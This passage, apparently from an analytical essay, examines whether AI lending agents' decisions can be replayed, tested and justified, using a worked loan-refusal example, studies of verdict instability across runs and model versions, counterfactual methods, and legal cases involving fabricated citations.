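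Han's rule ignores what each number refers to, so it would treat "income 3,000, debts 1,230" and "income 1,230, debts 3,000" as the same. Longer chains also contain more steps that could differ, so the score would fall even if each step were equally reliable. The results still show that agreement on the verdict is weak evidence about the process. In a related test with ten copies, the written record differed between runs in all 32 cases, while the verdict differed in 25.

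### Four studies of repeated financial decisions

These comparisons come from a set of four studies in which Han examined why a financial firm may be unable to repeat its decisions.

The simplest case used a standard credit-scoring formula rather than a language model. Han trained the formula on 5,808 real applications, then updated it with more data, bringing the total to 7,745 applications. The code and thresholds stayed the same. On 1,937 other applications, the updated version was almost exactly as good as the original at telling risky applicants from safe ones, but the two reached different decisions on 23 applications, or 1.2%. For one applicant, the estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the threshold of 0.55, so a denial became a referral to a human.

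Each version gave the same score in all ten runs. A bank that had kept only the new version could get perfectly consistent results but not reproduce the denial, and its explanation of the new result would describe the wrong formula. Han reproduced the denial by running the old version. Changing the factors cited for the denial then turned it into a referral, as the explanation predicted. All 23 applicants had started within 0.0161 of a threshold, so a bank could identify in advance the decisions that an update is most likely to change.

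Another study tested whether a language model's verdicts change when its provider releases new versions. Han ran the 32 invented cases on four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days, three times each. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in every case, and agreement then fell to 29 of 32. Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases differed from the first in different cases, so a firm could not tell from the agreement rate which old decisions were affected.

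Providers can also withdraw the settings that a replay needs. Claude Opus 5, for example, does not accept a temperature of zero. At the provider's default settings, it changed its usual verdict in one of 960 runs, referring a clear credit approval to a human because of a single late payment. A smaller hosted model at temperature zero changed its verdict in one of 320 runs, and a small model on Han's own machine never did. Han acknowledges that one change is too few to estimate a rate, but it is enough to disprove a claim that a hosted model always gives the same verdict.

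The third study varied how many agents shared the work. At temperature zero, a single agent and a chain of ten each gave the same verdicts in every run, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Changing how agents pass on work can therefore change lending decisions even if nobody edits the lending policy. Han also tried chains of up to fifty agents without fixing the temperature. On average, the most common verdict made up 91% of runs with one agent, 75% with five and 88% with forty. The rise at forty was misleading, because the system had begun to treat different cases alike. It escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, some of which a single agent had cleared. Larger chains also involve more text and more calls, so the length of the chain may not be the only cause.

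Han tested models on 32 real credit applications, of which the old scoring formula had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. One small model at temperature zero produced word-for-word identical records in every repetition, which would earn it a perfect score for exact replay, but it approved all 32 applicants. In chains of fifty agents without a fixed temperature, the same model denied 30 applicants, while a larger one referred 30. The formula's decisions are not necessarily correct, but a model that gives everyone the same answer is not assessing individual applicants. These models had 3 and 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably distinguish the applicants better. Even so, an auditor should ask for results on clearly different applications along with any figure for consistency.

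### The verifiability gap

Han uses the term "verifiability gap" for the shortfall between the verification that a decision requires and the verification that the surviving evidence allows:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

Both quantities are specific to each decision and depend on who checks it, by what standard and how long afterwards. An agent that only summarises a loan application for an employee requires less verification than one that can refuse the loan on its own. A lender can therefore close the gap between them by keeping better evidence or by giving the agent less authority. Explanation and reproduction are both forms of verification, and the standard determines whether the lender needs one or both.

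If nothing changes, the lender can rerun the refusal six months later as easily as the next day, but a model update can make a rerun impossible overnight. Han concludes that firms should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the available evidence changes, instead of waiting for an annual review.

The formula does not give a number for a real refusal, and Han does not try to calculate one, but Han does offer a version in bits, the unit of information. If eight equally likely processes could have produced the verdict "refuse", it takes three bits to identify which one did. A record that holds only one bit, such as whether the agent consulted the credit bureau, leaves a gap of two bits. But the formula counts all stored information, including bits that have nothing to do with the process. A lender could reduce the calculated gap to zero by storing the applicant's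 address, so a gap of zero is necessary for reconstructing the decision but not sufficient.

The gap may affect many firms at once if they depend on the same supplier. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two underwriting systems evaluated between 78% and 90% of automated decisions each year. The data show that lenders depend on the same systems, but not whether they could still run old versions.

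### Ways to keep a decision repeatable

The available remedies preserve different things:

| Remedy | What it allows | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software and hardware | Exact replay | Control of the server, or a host that offers deterministic serving | An update or a new processor can end it |
| Preserved model version | Reruns with the original or altered inputs | A copy of the weights, or a host that keeps the version available | The output may still vary from run to run |
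| Stored outputs | Reading what happened without a rerun | Records made at the time | Nobody can test what a different input would have done |
| Explicit rules for the final decision | The same verdict whenever the facts are the same | A policy precise enough to program | The model may extract the wrong facts |
| A fixed check on variable results | Rejecting results outside set limits | Conditions that the lender sets in advance | Opposite verdicts may both pass |

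Storing outputs is the cheapest protection, and a lender can do it even if its host refuses to cooperate. If the record includes the original replies from the credit bureau and the model, an investigator can follow the agent's steps as they happened. But replaying the record will always end in the same refusal. To find out whether the agent would have approved the loan without the €200 debt, the investigator needs the model itself. A lender can make this possible by running an open-weight model on its own machines and archiving each version. Otherwise, it depends on how long the host keeps old versions. Han's results also show that even a fixed version may not reproduce its outputs exactly.

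Using explicit rules to make the final decision avoids much of the problem. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then makes the decision. It also lists any assumptions about missing information and the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse the result.

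The researchers compared VERDICT with language models that made the whole decision themselves. They gave these models a policy for missing information, such as whether to assume that an unmentioned illness is absent. Even when the researchers applied the policy to one condition at a time, the models' decisions agreed with it in only 71% to 81% of cases. In another test, the researchers altered the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. The best of these models then accepted 65% of the patients, and the worst accepted 27%. These rates are approximate because a clinician found only about four in five of the sampled alterations valid. With VERDICT, the change from rejection to acceptance follows from the logic, provided that the translation is correct.

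VERDICT was also more accurate than the alternatives on both sets of cases. In one set, errors in translating the text affected 10 of 363 decisions. Disagreements over missing information accounted for 31 of the 59 decisions where VERDICT differed from the official answers. The patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so these error rates may not hold in a hospital or a bank.

In the loan case, a model could extract the income, debts and employment dates, and a short program could apply the policy. The lender would first have to write down what can outweigh a debt ratio above 40%, such as two years with the same employer. Two runs that extract the same facts would then always give the same verdict. But the model might read a period of freelance work as employment in one run and as a gap in the next, and the program would then give different verdicts. The lender could store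 the extracted facts and ask the applicant to confirm them before the program decides. This would also have given the applicant a chance to point out the paid-off debt.

Some decisions need more room for judgement than such rules leave. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting a model vary within a bounded part of a process and checking its result before it takes effect. The organisation decides beforehand which properties of the result matter, and the conditions for accepting it stay fixed during the run. Two results that share these properties count as equivalent, even if the model reached them differently. Mandl and colleagues developed the idea for software, where two differently written programs can pass the same tests, and have not tested it experimentally.

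The design suits lending less well. A check could confirm that the agent used the correct figures and cited only reasons the policy allows, but at 41% an approval and a refusal might both pass. Mandl and colleagues accept that several results may be admissible, and suggest tighter limits, more fixed rules, a comparison of several runs or human review where the stakes are high. The check also has to come before any step that is hard to undo, such as reporting the refusal to a database that other lenders consult.

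Earlier checks may make an agent more consistent than later ones. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments by Dhage in which limiting an agent's possible states, dictating its choice of tools and checking its output had mixed effects on consistency. Most configurations became fully repeatable only when the system also checked the agent's plan before the agent used any tools. A more radical design, which they call the limiting case, uses the language model only to write a program in advance. People can test that program, which then makes every decision without the model.

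### What a fixed answer can hide

Joshi and colleagues oppose making identical output the general goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and they argue that always returning a single one conceals how uncertain the model is. In their experiments, tests that collected one fixed answer per question underestimated how often models failed when the question was rephrased. Rare but dangerous answers appeared only when the researchers sampled many times. They recommend aiming instead for stable meaning and stable frequencies, so that each answer appears in the same share of runs when the set of runs is repeated.

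Suppose a lender's agent decides each loan application with a single word, drawn according to its probability. An applicant with a 51% chance of refusal and another with a 49% chance would face nearly the same odds. At a temperature of zero, the agent would refuse the first every time and approve the second every time. Anyone who reran the decisions would get the same results, but couldn't tell from them that the two applications had been almost tied.

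This objection applies to reducing a model to one answer, which exact replay does not require. Xin and colleagues' system can also repeat text that a model sampled at random, if it uses the same seed. The lender could let the agent sample as before, keep the seed and replay the refusal word for word if the applicant disputes it. The lender could then run the same file with other seeds. This applicant is refused in about three runs out of ten. Replaying the original seed would return the refusal every time, so the lender would need to run other seeds to find that the agent usually approves the loan.

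## Testing a decision that cannot be reproduced

The applicant or an ombudsman can still test a refusal that nobody can replay exactly. They can have the lender run the file many times and count how often the result changes. If the lender recorded the random draws, they can also change one step of the original run and see whether the refusal disappears. They can check the stated reason against documents without access to the agent.

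### Counting reversals

Earlier examples supposed that the agent refuses this file in three runs out of ten. Suppose instead that it usually refuses. At an ombudsman's request, the lender runs the file 50 times, and the agent refuses 38 times and approves 12. The reversal rate is the share of repeated runs that reverse the disputed decision, here 12 out of 50, or 24%. It excludes the original refusal. Applicants rarely dispute approvals, so nearly every disputed file starts with a refusal, and counting it would make the agent look more consistent than it is.

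Another 50 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, puts the true rate between about 14% and 37% with 95% confidence. Fifty runs are enough to show that chance affected the outcome, but not whether the agent would approve this file one time in seven or one time in three. With 48 reversals in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to between 19% and 30%.

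A test that finds no reversals also leaves some doubt. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no reversals in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A lender that finds none in 300 runs can therefore say that the rate is probably below 1%. By the same standard, a lender that finds none in ten runs can rule out only rates above about 26%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they are not if the host reuses a seed or returns stored replies. Runs on a single afternoon may also share a server load or a date. If 50 such runs contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval around 24% would widen to about 8–55%. The lender should therefore spread the runs over several days and set the date in the model's instructions to that of the original decision.

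They also assume that the system has not changed since the day of the refusal. If the host has replaced the model since September, the 24% describes the new model, and Han's comparison of successive releases showed that verdicts on old cases can change. The lender can still report the rate, but only as evidence about its current agent.

Each run should repeat the agent's whole procedure. Giving the model the finished analysis and asking only for the verdict might use less computation, but it would leave out any variation in how the agent reads the credit report. Fu and colleagues also expect shorter answers to vary less, so this shortcut could make the agent look steadier than it is.

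### Taking a majority vote

The lender could reduce the reversals by running the agent five times on every file and following the majority. If each run has a 76% probability of refusing, the majority would refuse about 91% of the time. Across the interval for the reversal rate, that figure ranges from 73% to 98%.

The vote makes the outcome more consistent but adds no reason for it. It raises the chance of refusal from 76% to 91%, whether or not refusal is correct. All five runs read the same file, so if the file lists a debt that no longer exists, every run starts from that error.

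*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that grade answers. It finds that the value of consistency depends on how well the verdicts match the correct ones, on the voting rule and on how serious it is to leave a case undecided. A lender would therefore have to test voting on files whose correct outcome it knows. It should also record the tally, because otherwise a refusal decided three to two looks the same on file as a unanimous one.

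The same paper distinguishes consistency across repeated calls from consistency across reworded prompts, and shows that a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. For example, the agent might refuse 50 times out of 50 when the instructions mention "debt payments" and approve when they mention "monthly obligations". The lender should test rewordings separately, because if they were mixed into the 50 runs, it couldn't tell whether chance or wording caused a reversal.

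### Legal questions asked repeatedly

Legal questions are a useful comparison because they also often require weighing a flexible standard against the facts of a case. When the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, decided *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Newsom wrote a separate opinion about asking chatbots what words mean. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked Claude twice for the ordinary meaning of the phrase and got slightly different answers, which unsettled him because a printed dictionary does not change within seconds.

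Newsom then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but all described some tangible force, whether by touch or with a device. He called this a "common core" and concluded that the variation was harmless, since people stopped in the street would also explain the phrase in different words.

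Newsom asked for a definition, not for a verdict on the robber's conduct. Two definitions can mean the same thing in different words, but an approval and a refusal are opposite outcomes. His optimism is questionable even for definitions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested a range of newer models on questions of ordinary meaning, found them unstable and advised caution.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. A model condensed each case into five paragraphs that changed the names and included the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then asked each of the three models 20 times per case, at a temperature of zero, which party should win. Claude 3.5's answer varied across the 20 runs in 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o's in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5's in 50.4%.

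A case counts as unstable in these percentages whether one answer in 20 differed or ten did. The percentages also leave out some unstable cases, because a model that reverses its answer 5% of the time has a 36% chance of giving the same answer 20 times in a row. The cases were difficult by design, and newer models have replaced the three models tested. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current lending agent reverses its decisions.

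A legal expert also read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. An ombudsman who finds the agent's reasoning sensible therefore cannot infer that another run would produce the same decision. The models also tended to be unstable on different cases. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, compared with the 11.5 expected by chance. Running the applicant's file on another company's model would therefore reveal little about the lender's model.

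Newer models have done much better on a question with a clear answer. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Kansas limited part of the damages to $250,000, and Nebraska had no limit. Some versions of the case used a fixed rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time.

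The two studies do not conflict, because the designers had built a correct answer into each version, while the appeals cases had divided experienced judges. Posner and Saran also caution that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. The same applies to the lender's guideline. If the agent refuses a file at 41% in all 50 runs, it may be treating 40% as a fixed limit. The lender could test this by running a file with the same ratio and a strong point in the applicant's favour, such as ten years with one employer.

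An average rate of disagreement between runs can hide the files that matter most. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model compared pairs of answers from other models on 50 tasks, ten times each at a temperature of zero. It chose the same answer every time on 40 tasks. On the other ten, about a third of all pairs of runs disagreed, but the average over all 50 was 6.4%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average near 14% for each of two models, one of which reached 56% on a single reasoning task. A lender therefore can't answer an applicant whose file is close to the guideline by citing its agent's average consistency. It has to measure the rate on that applicant's file.

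The forum should also ask whether the lender counted reversals or disagreeing pairs of runs. In the loan example, the reversal rate is 24% and the rate of disagreeing pairs is 37%.

A low reversal rate does not show that the verdict is correct or that the reasons are stable. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled each of 30 legal items twelve times under slightly different conditions. It gave 25 of them the same label every time, but four of those labels were wrong. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), models checked whether texts followed instructions. Their verdicts were more than 99% stable, but the evidence they cited varied far more, and its stability was about 72% for one simple check. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with the same settings and seed. The agreement score was 78.3%, so if each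 run had listed 100 issues, about 78 would have appeared on both lists. Anyone who counts reversals should therefore also record the reason each run gives.

### Changing one step of the run

A reversal rate measures how much the result depends on chance, but it does not identify the step that led to the refusal. An investigator can look for that step by changing what happened there and letting the agent continue. Mahale's artificial chain of four steps is simple enough to calculate the right answer by hand:

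1. An idle step picks 0 or 1 at random, and nothing depends on it.
2. A retrieval picks 0 or 1 at random.
3. Another idle step picks 0 or 1 at random, and again nothing depends on it.
4. A tool call copies the retrieval's number with a probability of 90% and otherwise reverses it.

The result is the average of the numbers from the retrieval and the tool call. In the run under investigation, the steps gave 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the result was 1. The retrieval was decisive because its number is part of the average and it also determines what the tool call copies.

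To measure a step's effect, the investigator redraws its random number many times and compares the average result with the original 1. If all later steps also use new random draws, redrawing step 1 reruns the retrieval and the tool call, and each now gives 1 only half the time. The average result falls to 0.5, so the idle step appears to have an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval also gives −0.50. The two effects are equal on every run of the chain, so a larger sample would not separate them. The original result was above average, and rerunning most of the chain brings it back to the average whichever step the investigator meant to test.

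Now suppose the later steps reuse their original draws. Redrawing step 1 changes nothing else, so its effect is zero. Redrawing the retrieval gives 1 half the time, and the result stays at 1. The other half of the time it gives 0, the tool call copies the 0, and the result is 0. The average is again 0.5, but this time the retrieval caused the drop.

| Step | Effect with new draws | Effect with original draws | Direct part | Part through later steps |
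|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3. Idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The last two columns split the effect with original draws into a direct part and a part that passes through the tool call. To isolate the retrieval's direct part, the investigator holds the tool call at its original value of 1. The result is then 1 or 0.5, averaging 0.75, so the direct part is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 passes through the tool call.

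### When a zero is misleading

With the original draws, an idle step always has an effect of zero, but a step that mattered can also have an effect of zero. In a run where the retrieval gives 1 and the tool call happens to reverse it to 0, the result is 0.5. If the investigator changes the retrieval to 0, the tool call reverses that to 1, and the result is again 0.5. The retrieval's direct contribution and its contribution through the tool call cancel out. Holding the tool call at 0 isolates the direct contribution, which is again −0.25.

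In 20,000 simulated runs, the tool call reversed the number 9.7% of the time, close to the expected 10%. The influences cancel exactly because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight in the result, and the exact cancellation disappeared when Mahale gave them unequal weights. Nobody knows how often influences cancel in real agents, and nobody can find out from a single run. An investigator who finds no effect should therefore check the direct part of a step's influence before calling the step irrelevant.

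A measured effect of zero can also mean that the test changed nothing. If the agent always fetches the credit report, it will fetch the same report each time that decision is redrawn, so the measured effect is zero even if the report determined the outcome. Mahale recommends reading each effect together with the share of redraws that changed the step. To test the credit report's effect, the investigator would have to replace its content instead.

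Some steps influence a decision in opposite directions, as when a document supports approval directly but also leads a later check to raise a warning. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct influence is −0.10 and the influence through later steps is +0.40, so the total is +0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 would give the absurd result that 133% of the influence passed through later steps, so the investigator should report the two influences separately, with their signs.

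### Reusing the draws in a language model

Reusing draws is harder with a language model, because the same random number can select a different word once the text before it has changed. Suppose the model gives "however" a 10% probability of being the next word, "refuse" 50% and "approve" 40%. A common method places these probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, so "refuse" covers the range from 0.10 to 0.60 and a draw of 0.58 selects it.

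The investigator now makes a small change earlier in the file. The probability of "however" drops to 5% and that of "approve" rises to 45%, while "refuse" stays at 50%. The stretch for "refuse" now runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so the draw of 0.58 selects "approve". The verdict has changed even though the model is as likely to refuse as before.

A better method, called maximal coupling, keeps the original word as often as the new probabilities allow. In this example it would always keep "refuse". Mahale compared the two methods on invented probabilities for 32 words, with a moderate difference between the original and the changed version. Maximal coupling chose the same word 82% of the time, while simply reusing the draws did so 41% of the time. With 100,000 words, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary, simple reuse fell as low as 0.4% in some tests, while maximal coupling stayed at 82%.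 Maximal coupling requires the probabilities from the original run.

Before changing anything, the investigator should replay the run as it was. If the replay sometimes ends in approval, something other than the original draws is affecting the result, perhaps the server's load. Mahale would not accept any effect smaller than this background variation. The method has not yet been tried on a language model or a working lending agent.

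If the host did not record any of the random draws, the investigator can only rerun the system on the original file and a changed one and compare how often the refusal is reversed with each. This comparison cannot show whether the change would have altered the outcome of the run that refused the applicant.

### Testing the evidence a model cites

A related test needs no recorded draws. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked models to name the sentences that supported their answers, then repeated the question with only those sentences as the source. The cited sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are older models, but the test works with any model.

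Lin and colleagues also built a tool that searches for a short passage that reproduces the model's answer, where removing any sentence would change that answer. One intended use is a database of police records, where journalists want to check which officer a model has named without reading an entire 35-page document.

The lender could test the refused loan by giving the agent only the debt ratio and the policy. If the agent refused in 76% of runs with the whole file but in only 20% with these two items, the ratio alone would not explain the refusal. The lender would need many runs, because a single yes-or-no answer can easily match the original by chance. Even if the agent usually refused with only these two items, that would not prove the ratio caused the original refusal, because the employment gap alone might also be enough.

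### Checking the reason without the agent

The applicant can often test the stated reason without running the system. Suppose the outdated entry in the file is a repaid debt of €60 a month, not €200 as in earlier examples. The lender's letter states that debt payments of €1,230 take up 41% of income and exceed the 40% guideline. Without the repaid debt, the payments are €1,170, or 39% of the €3,000 monthly income, which is within the guideline. The stated reason is therefore false, and the applicant can prove it with a bank statement and simple arithmetic.

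Rerunning the agent cannot make that reason valid, because each run would read the same wrong entry. If the agent also refused the corrected file, the lender would have to find out why and give a different reason, which the applicant could then check.

How far an applicant can get depends on the kind of reason:

| Stated reason | What the applicant can check | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
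| "Your debts take up 41% of your income" | Each debt, the income and the division | Bank statements and payslips |
| "Our guideline is 40%" | Whether the policy said so on that day, and whether it allows exceptions | The policy as it read on 14 September |
| "You had a gap in your employment" | The dates | Contracts or payslips |
| "Your risk score was too high" | Nothing without the lender's help | The data and the formula behind the score |

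### The Bombay customs order

In a recent Indian case, the reasons given for a decision could be checked. On 11 August 2026 the customs commissioner in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics. The order relied on two judgments of India's Supreme Court that the company could not find in any law report or database. The company asked for copies on 1 September and received none. It argued before the Bombay High Court that the commissioner had used AI without independent thought. On 30 October the court quashed the order with the consent of the customs authorities, who agreed to reconsider the matter.

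Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) explains why the company could find this flaw. Supreme Court judgments are public, so the company could look for them without access to the commissioner's software or files. If the order had rested on an unexplained risk score, the company would have had to ask the authority how the score arose. Asking would have helped only if the authority had kept the underlying data and someone empowered to rerun the score could do so.

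The case establishes less than some headlines suggest. Contestability points out that the court's order does not record that the judges looked up the citations, that the authorities admitted using AI, or how the commissioner drafted his order. The customs authorities did not defend the commissioner's order, so the court did not need to settle these points. The origin of the citations hardly mattered to the company, because a nonexistent judgment cannot support an order, whether a model or a careless official invented it.

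India's Supreme Court did check the citations in a similar case, *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026), which concerned a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. The judges looked up the sources one by one. Some did not exist or had false citations, and others were real cases that did not support the conclusions the official drew from them. Quanta relied on this ruling, according to Neha Joshi's report, *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* (2026).

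Checking a citation means reading the source as well as finding it. A lender's letter might correctly cite page 12 of its policy as the source of a 40% limit, but that page might describe 40% as a guideline with exceptions. The applicant would need the full text to notice this.

The Supreme Court also quoted one of its earlier rulings, under which a decision that relies on invented precedents is void whether or not they affected the outcome. Nobody therefore has to rerun a model to find out whether the official would have imposed the same penalty without them. The ruling concerns courts and public authorities in India, so a private lender elsewhere could still argue that an error in its letter made no difference.

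Factual statements can be wrong in the same way as citations. In an earlier tax case before the Bombay High Court, reported by Bar and Bench, an official recorded that a supplier had sent no reply, although the supplier had sent a detailed one. The official also cited three precedents that nobody could find. A copy of the reply was enough to disprove the statement that none was sent, and the tax authority's lawyer conceded that the official appeared not to have considered it.

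A reason can also pass every such check without being the one that produced the decision. If the agent refused because of the employment gap, the applicant would find no error in a letter citing an accurate debt ratio of 41%.

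## Justifying the decision

Even if the agent refused the loan because of the employment gap, the debt ratio cited in the lender's letter may still be a good reason to refuse it. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act whether or not it moved anyone. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who donates blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, knowing that the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

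Even a faithful explanation of the refusal therefore does not justify it, because justification requires a standard that inspecting the agent cannot provide.

### The rule, the procedure and the outcome

The lender may have to defend its rule, its use of the agent and the result in this case, and each needs different evidence:

| What the lender defends | For the refused loan | What would support it | What could defeat it |
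|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Debt payments above 40% of income count against an application | Borrowers above 40% have defaulted more often | Borrowers at 41% default no more often than those at 39% |
| The use of this procedure | An agent whose answers vary weighs the ratio against the rest of the file | The agent predicts repayment better than the alternatives, and its errors do not fall mainly on one group | A short program would predict repayment equally well and never vary |
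| The outcome | This applicant does not get the loan | The figures are right and nothing in the file makes up for the ratio | The file lists a debt that the applicant has paid off |

Results can also count against a rule that looked sound in advance. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during an influenza outbreak, then finds that Black patients were four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The rule is still defensible if the white patients really were sicker, but much harder to defend if the hospital's tests missed illness in Black patients. Switching halfway through to treating the poorest patients might balance the totals, but the hospital would then have to disclose and justify the switch.

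### Reasons that people with different values can accept

A lender cannot justify a decision by citing a standard that only it accepts. Binns proposes borrowing the principle of public reason from political philosophy. Under this principle, rules that bind everyone must rest on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Even if the Pope knew God's will, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. Equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity are more plausible common ground.

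Binns applies the same test to claims about knowledge. An insurer may find that women drive more responsibly, but being a woman does not cause responsible driving. People who think that only causes are fair grounds for treating customers differently could reject a premium based on sex. Under the same test, tenants whom landlords used to favour for their religion cannot object if a new scoring system removes that advantage, because religion was never an acceptable reason to prefer them.

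An applicant who was refused a loan can assess the reason "people with heavy debts repay less often" without sharing the lender's outlook. If the lender can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, Binns thinks we may decide that its justification fails by default. But public reason helps more with excluding reasons than with choosing among those that remain. For example, debt limits of 38%, 40% and 42% might all rest on acceptable grounds.

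Pamuk raises a different objection in *Beyond Transparency*. No justification satisfies all actual citizens, so theories of this type rely on what idealised, reasonable citizens would accept. Pamuk argues that this treats real citizens as passive recipients of justifications and leaves them too little room to contest a system through politics.

### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they cannot readily understand it. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain. Patients trust such drugs largely because of clinical trials and the institutions that supervise them. Understanding a model also does not guarantee trust in it. If a simple and transparent program allocated donor organs by accepted medical criteria, but lowered a patient's chances by a tenth for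 driving a red sports car, anyone who understood it would trust it less.

Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with legal appeals, and they want people to review algorithmic decisions in the same way. An American appeal judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not investigate the trial judge's private motives. The appeal judge would disregard a suspicion that the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but not evidence of a bribe. Babic and colleagues also want humans to write the justifications, because facts about how a system behaves cannot determine which moral principle should take priority.

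The analogy is weaker when the lender writes its reasons after the agent has decided. The agent could reject an applicant because of ethnic origin, and the lender could then send a letter that makes a sound point about debt. Babic and colleagues would not defend that refusal, since they accept that a society may forbid the use of race whatever the consequences. But somebody has to find out whether race influenced the decision, which the letter would not reveal.

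Dancy (2023), in *Transparency*, shows how to get much of the knowledge that justification requires without inspecting the model's internals. To justify using an algorithm on people, a decision-maker must know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, the decision-maker must also know which facts influence the prediction. Statistical tests can measure accuracy and the distribution of risk, and changing the inputs can reveal the influences. A lender would need both kinds of knowledge, because repaying a loan is something a person does, and it can run both kinds of test on an agent that it rents.

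### The 2020 A-level grades

Pamuk is concerned with how a government system distributes benefits and burdens, which no single decision reveals. Officials could justify why one person got a particular result, the rule that produced it, the target that the system pursues, how well its designers trained it for that target, and its effects on society. Explanations for individuals focus on the person's result and the rule behind it. Pamuk wants officials to give a system-level justification, in which they publicly defend the target, the training and the social effects by standards that citizens settle politically.

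The worked example is the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, after the pandemic led the government to cancel the A-level exams. It used each school's past grades, each student's rank within the school, and past exam results in the subject. In a simplified version, a school where one student in twenty usually earned an A would get one A for a class of twenty. The student ranked second would get a B, even if she deserved an A and her teacher had predicted one. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions.

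This was not a learning system, and the simplified version would give the same grade every time. It would also be easy to explain to the student who came second: "Your school usually gets one A, and another student ranked above you." The trouble is that her grade would depend on how other students did in earlier years.

The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution close to past averages. According to Pamuk, this explanation let the public trace the results to particular choices and the people who made them. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Pamuk writes that the algorithm was legal, but people condemned it because it once again favoured private schools over state schools.

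The case is good evidence that a lawful, consistent and explainable system can still lack a justification. It is weaker evidence that the government's account of the system's design determined the outcome, because students received their grades together and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Rejected loan applicants rarely meet one another, so they would depend much more on the lender to publish which applicants its agent refuses.

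Publishing technical details is not enough to justify a decision. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released much of the data and method behind a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then reached conflicting conclusions about whether the tool was racially biased. Pamuk notes that the debate stayed largely among academics because county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum accessible to the affected families.

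### Justifying design choices

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, also prefers to question the people behind a system, but is more concerned with engineering. Somebody had reasons for deciding that the system was fit for its purpose. An institution should therefore be able to state what it wanted the system to do, which alternatives it rejected and how it tested the system, even if it cannot retrace how the system produced a particular output.

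Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed people repay more often, because they tend to earn more. The lender could accurately explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's clothes counted against them. Kroll would want the lender to find this during testing and reject the model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily dress better to get approved.

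Kroll argues that engineers can make even a system that needs random numbers repeat its results, so failing to do this where it is needed is malpractice. That was a demanding standard for hosted language models until recently, but it is easier to defend now that Xin and colleagues have made deterministic serving almost as fast as ordinary serving. A lender that chose a host without deterministic serving would have to justify that choice.

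*Trust Is Not Enough* calls it scapegoating to blame a harmful result on statistical error or chance. It accepts that some events are too random to predict, so no lender will foresee every default. But the lender chose to use a system with a certain error rate, and is usually in the best position to correct the harm. Telling an applicant that "the model's output varies" describes how the refusal came about but gives them no reason to accept it.

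### Reasons about one's own case

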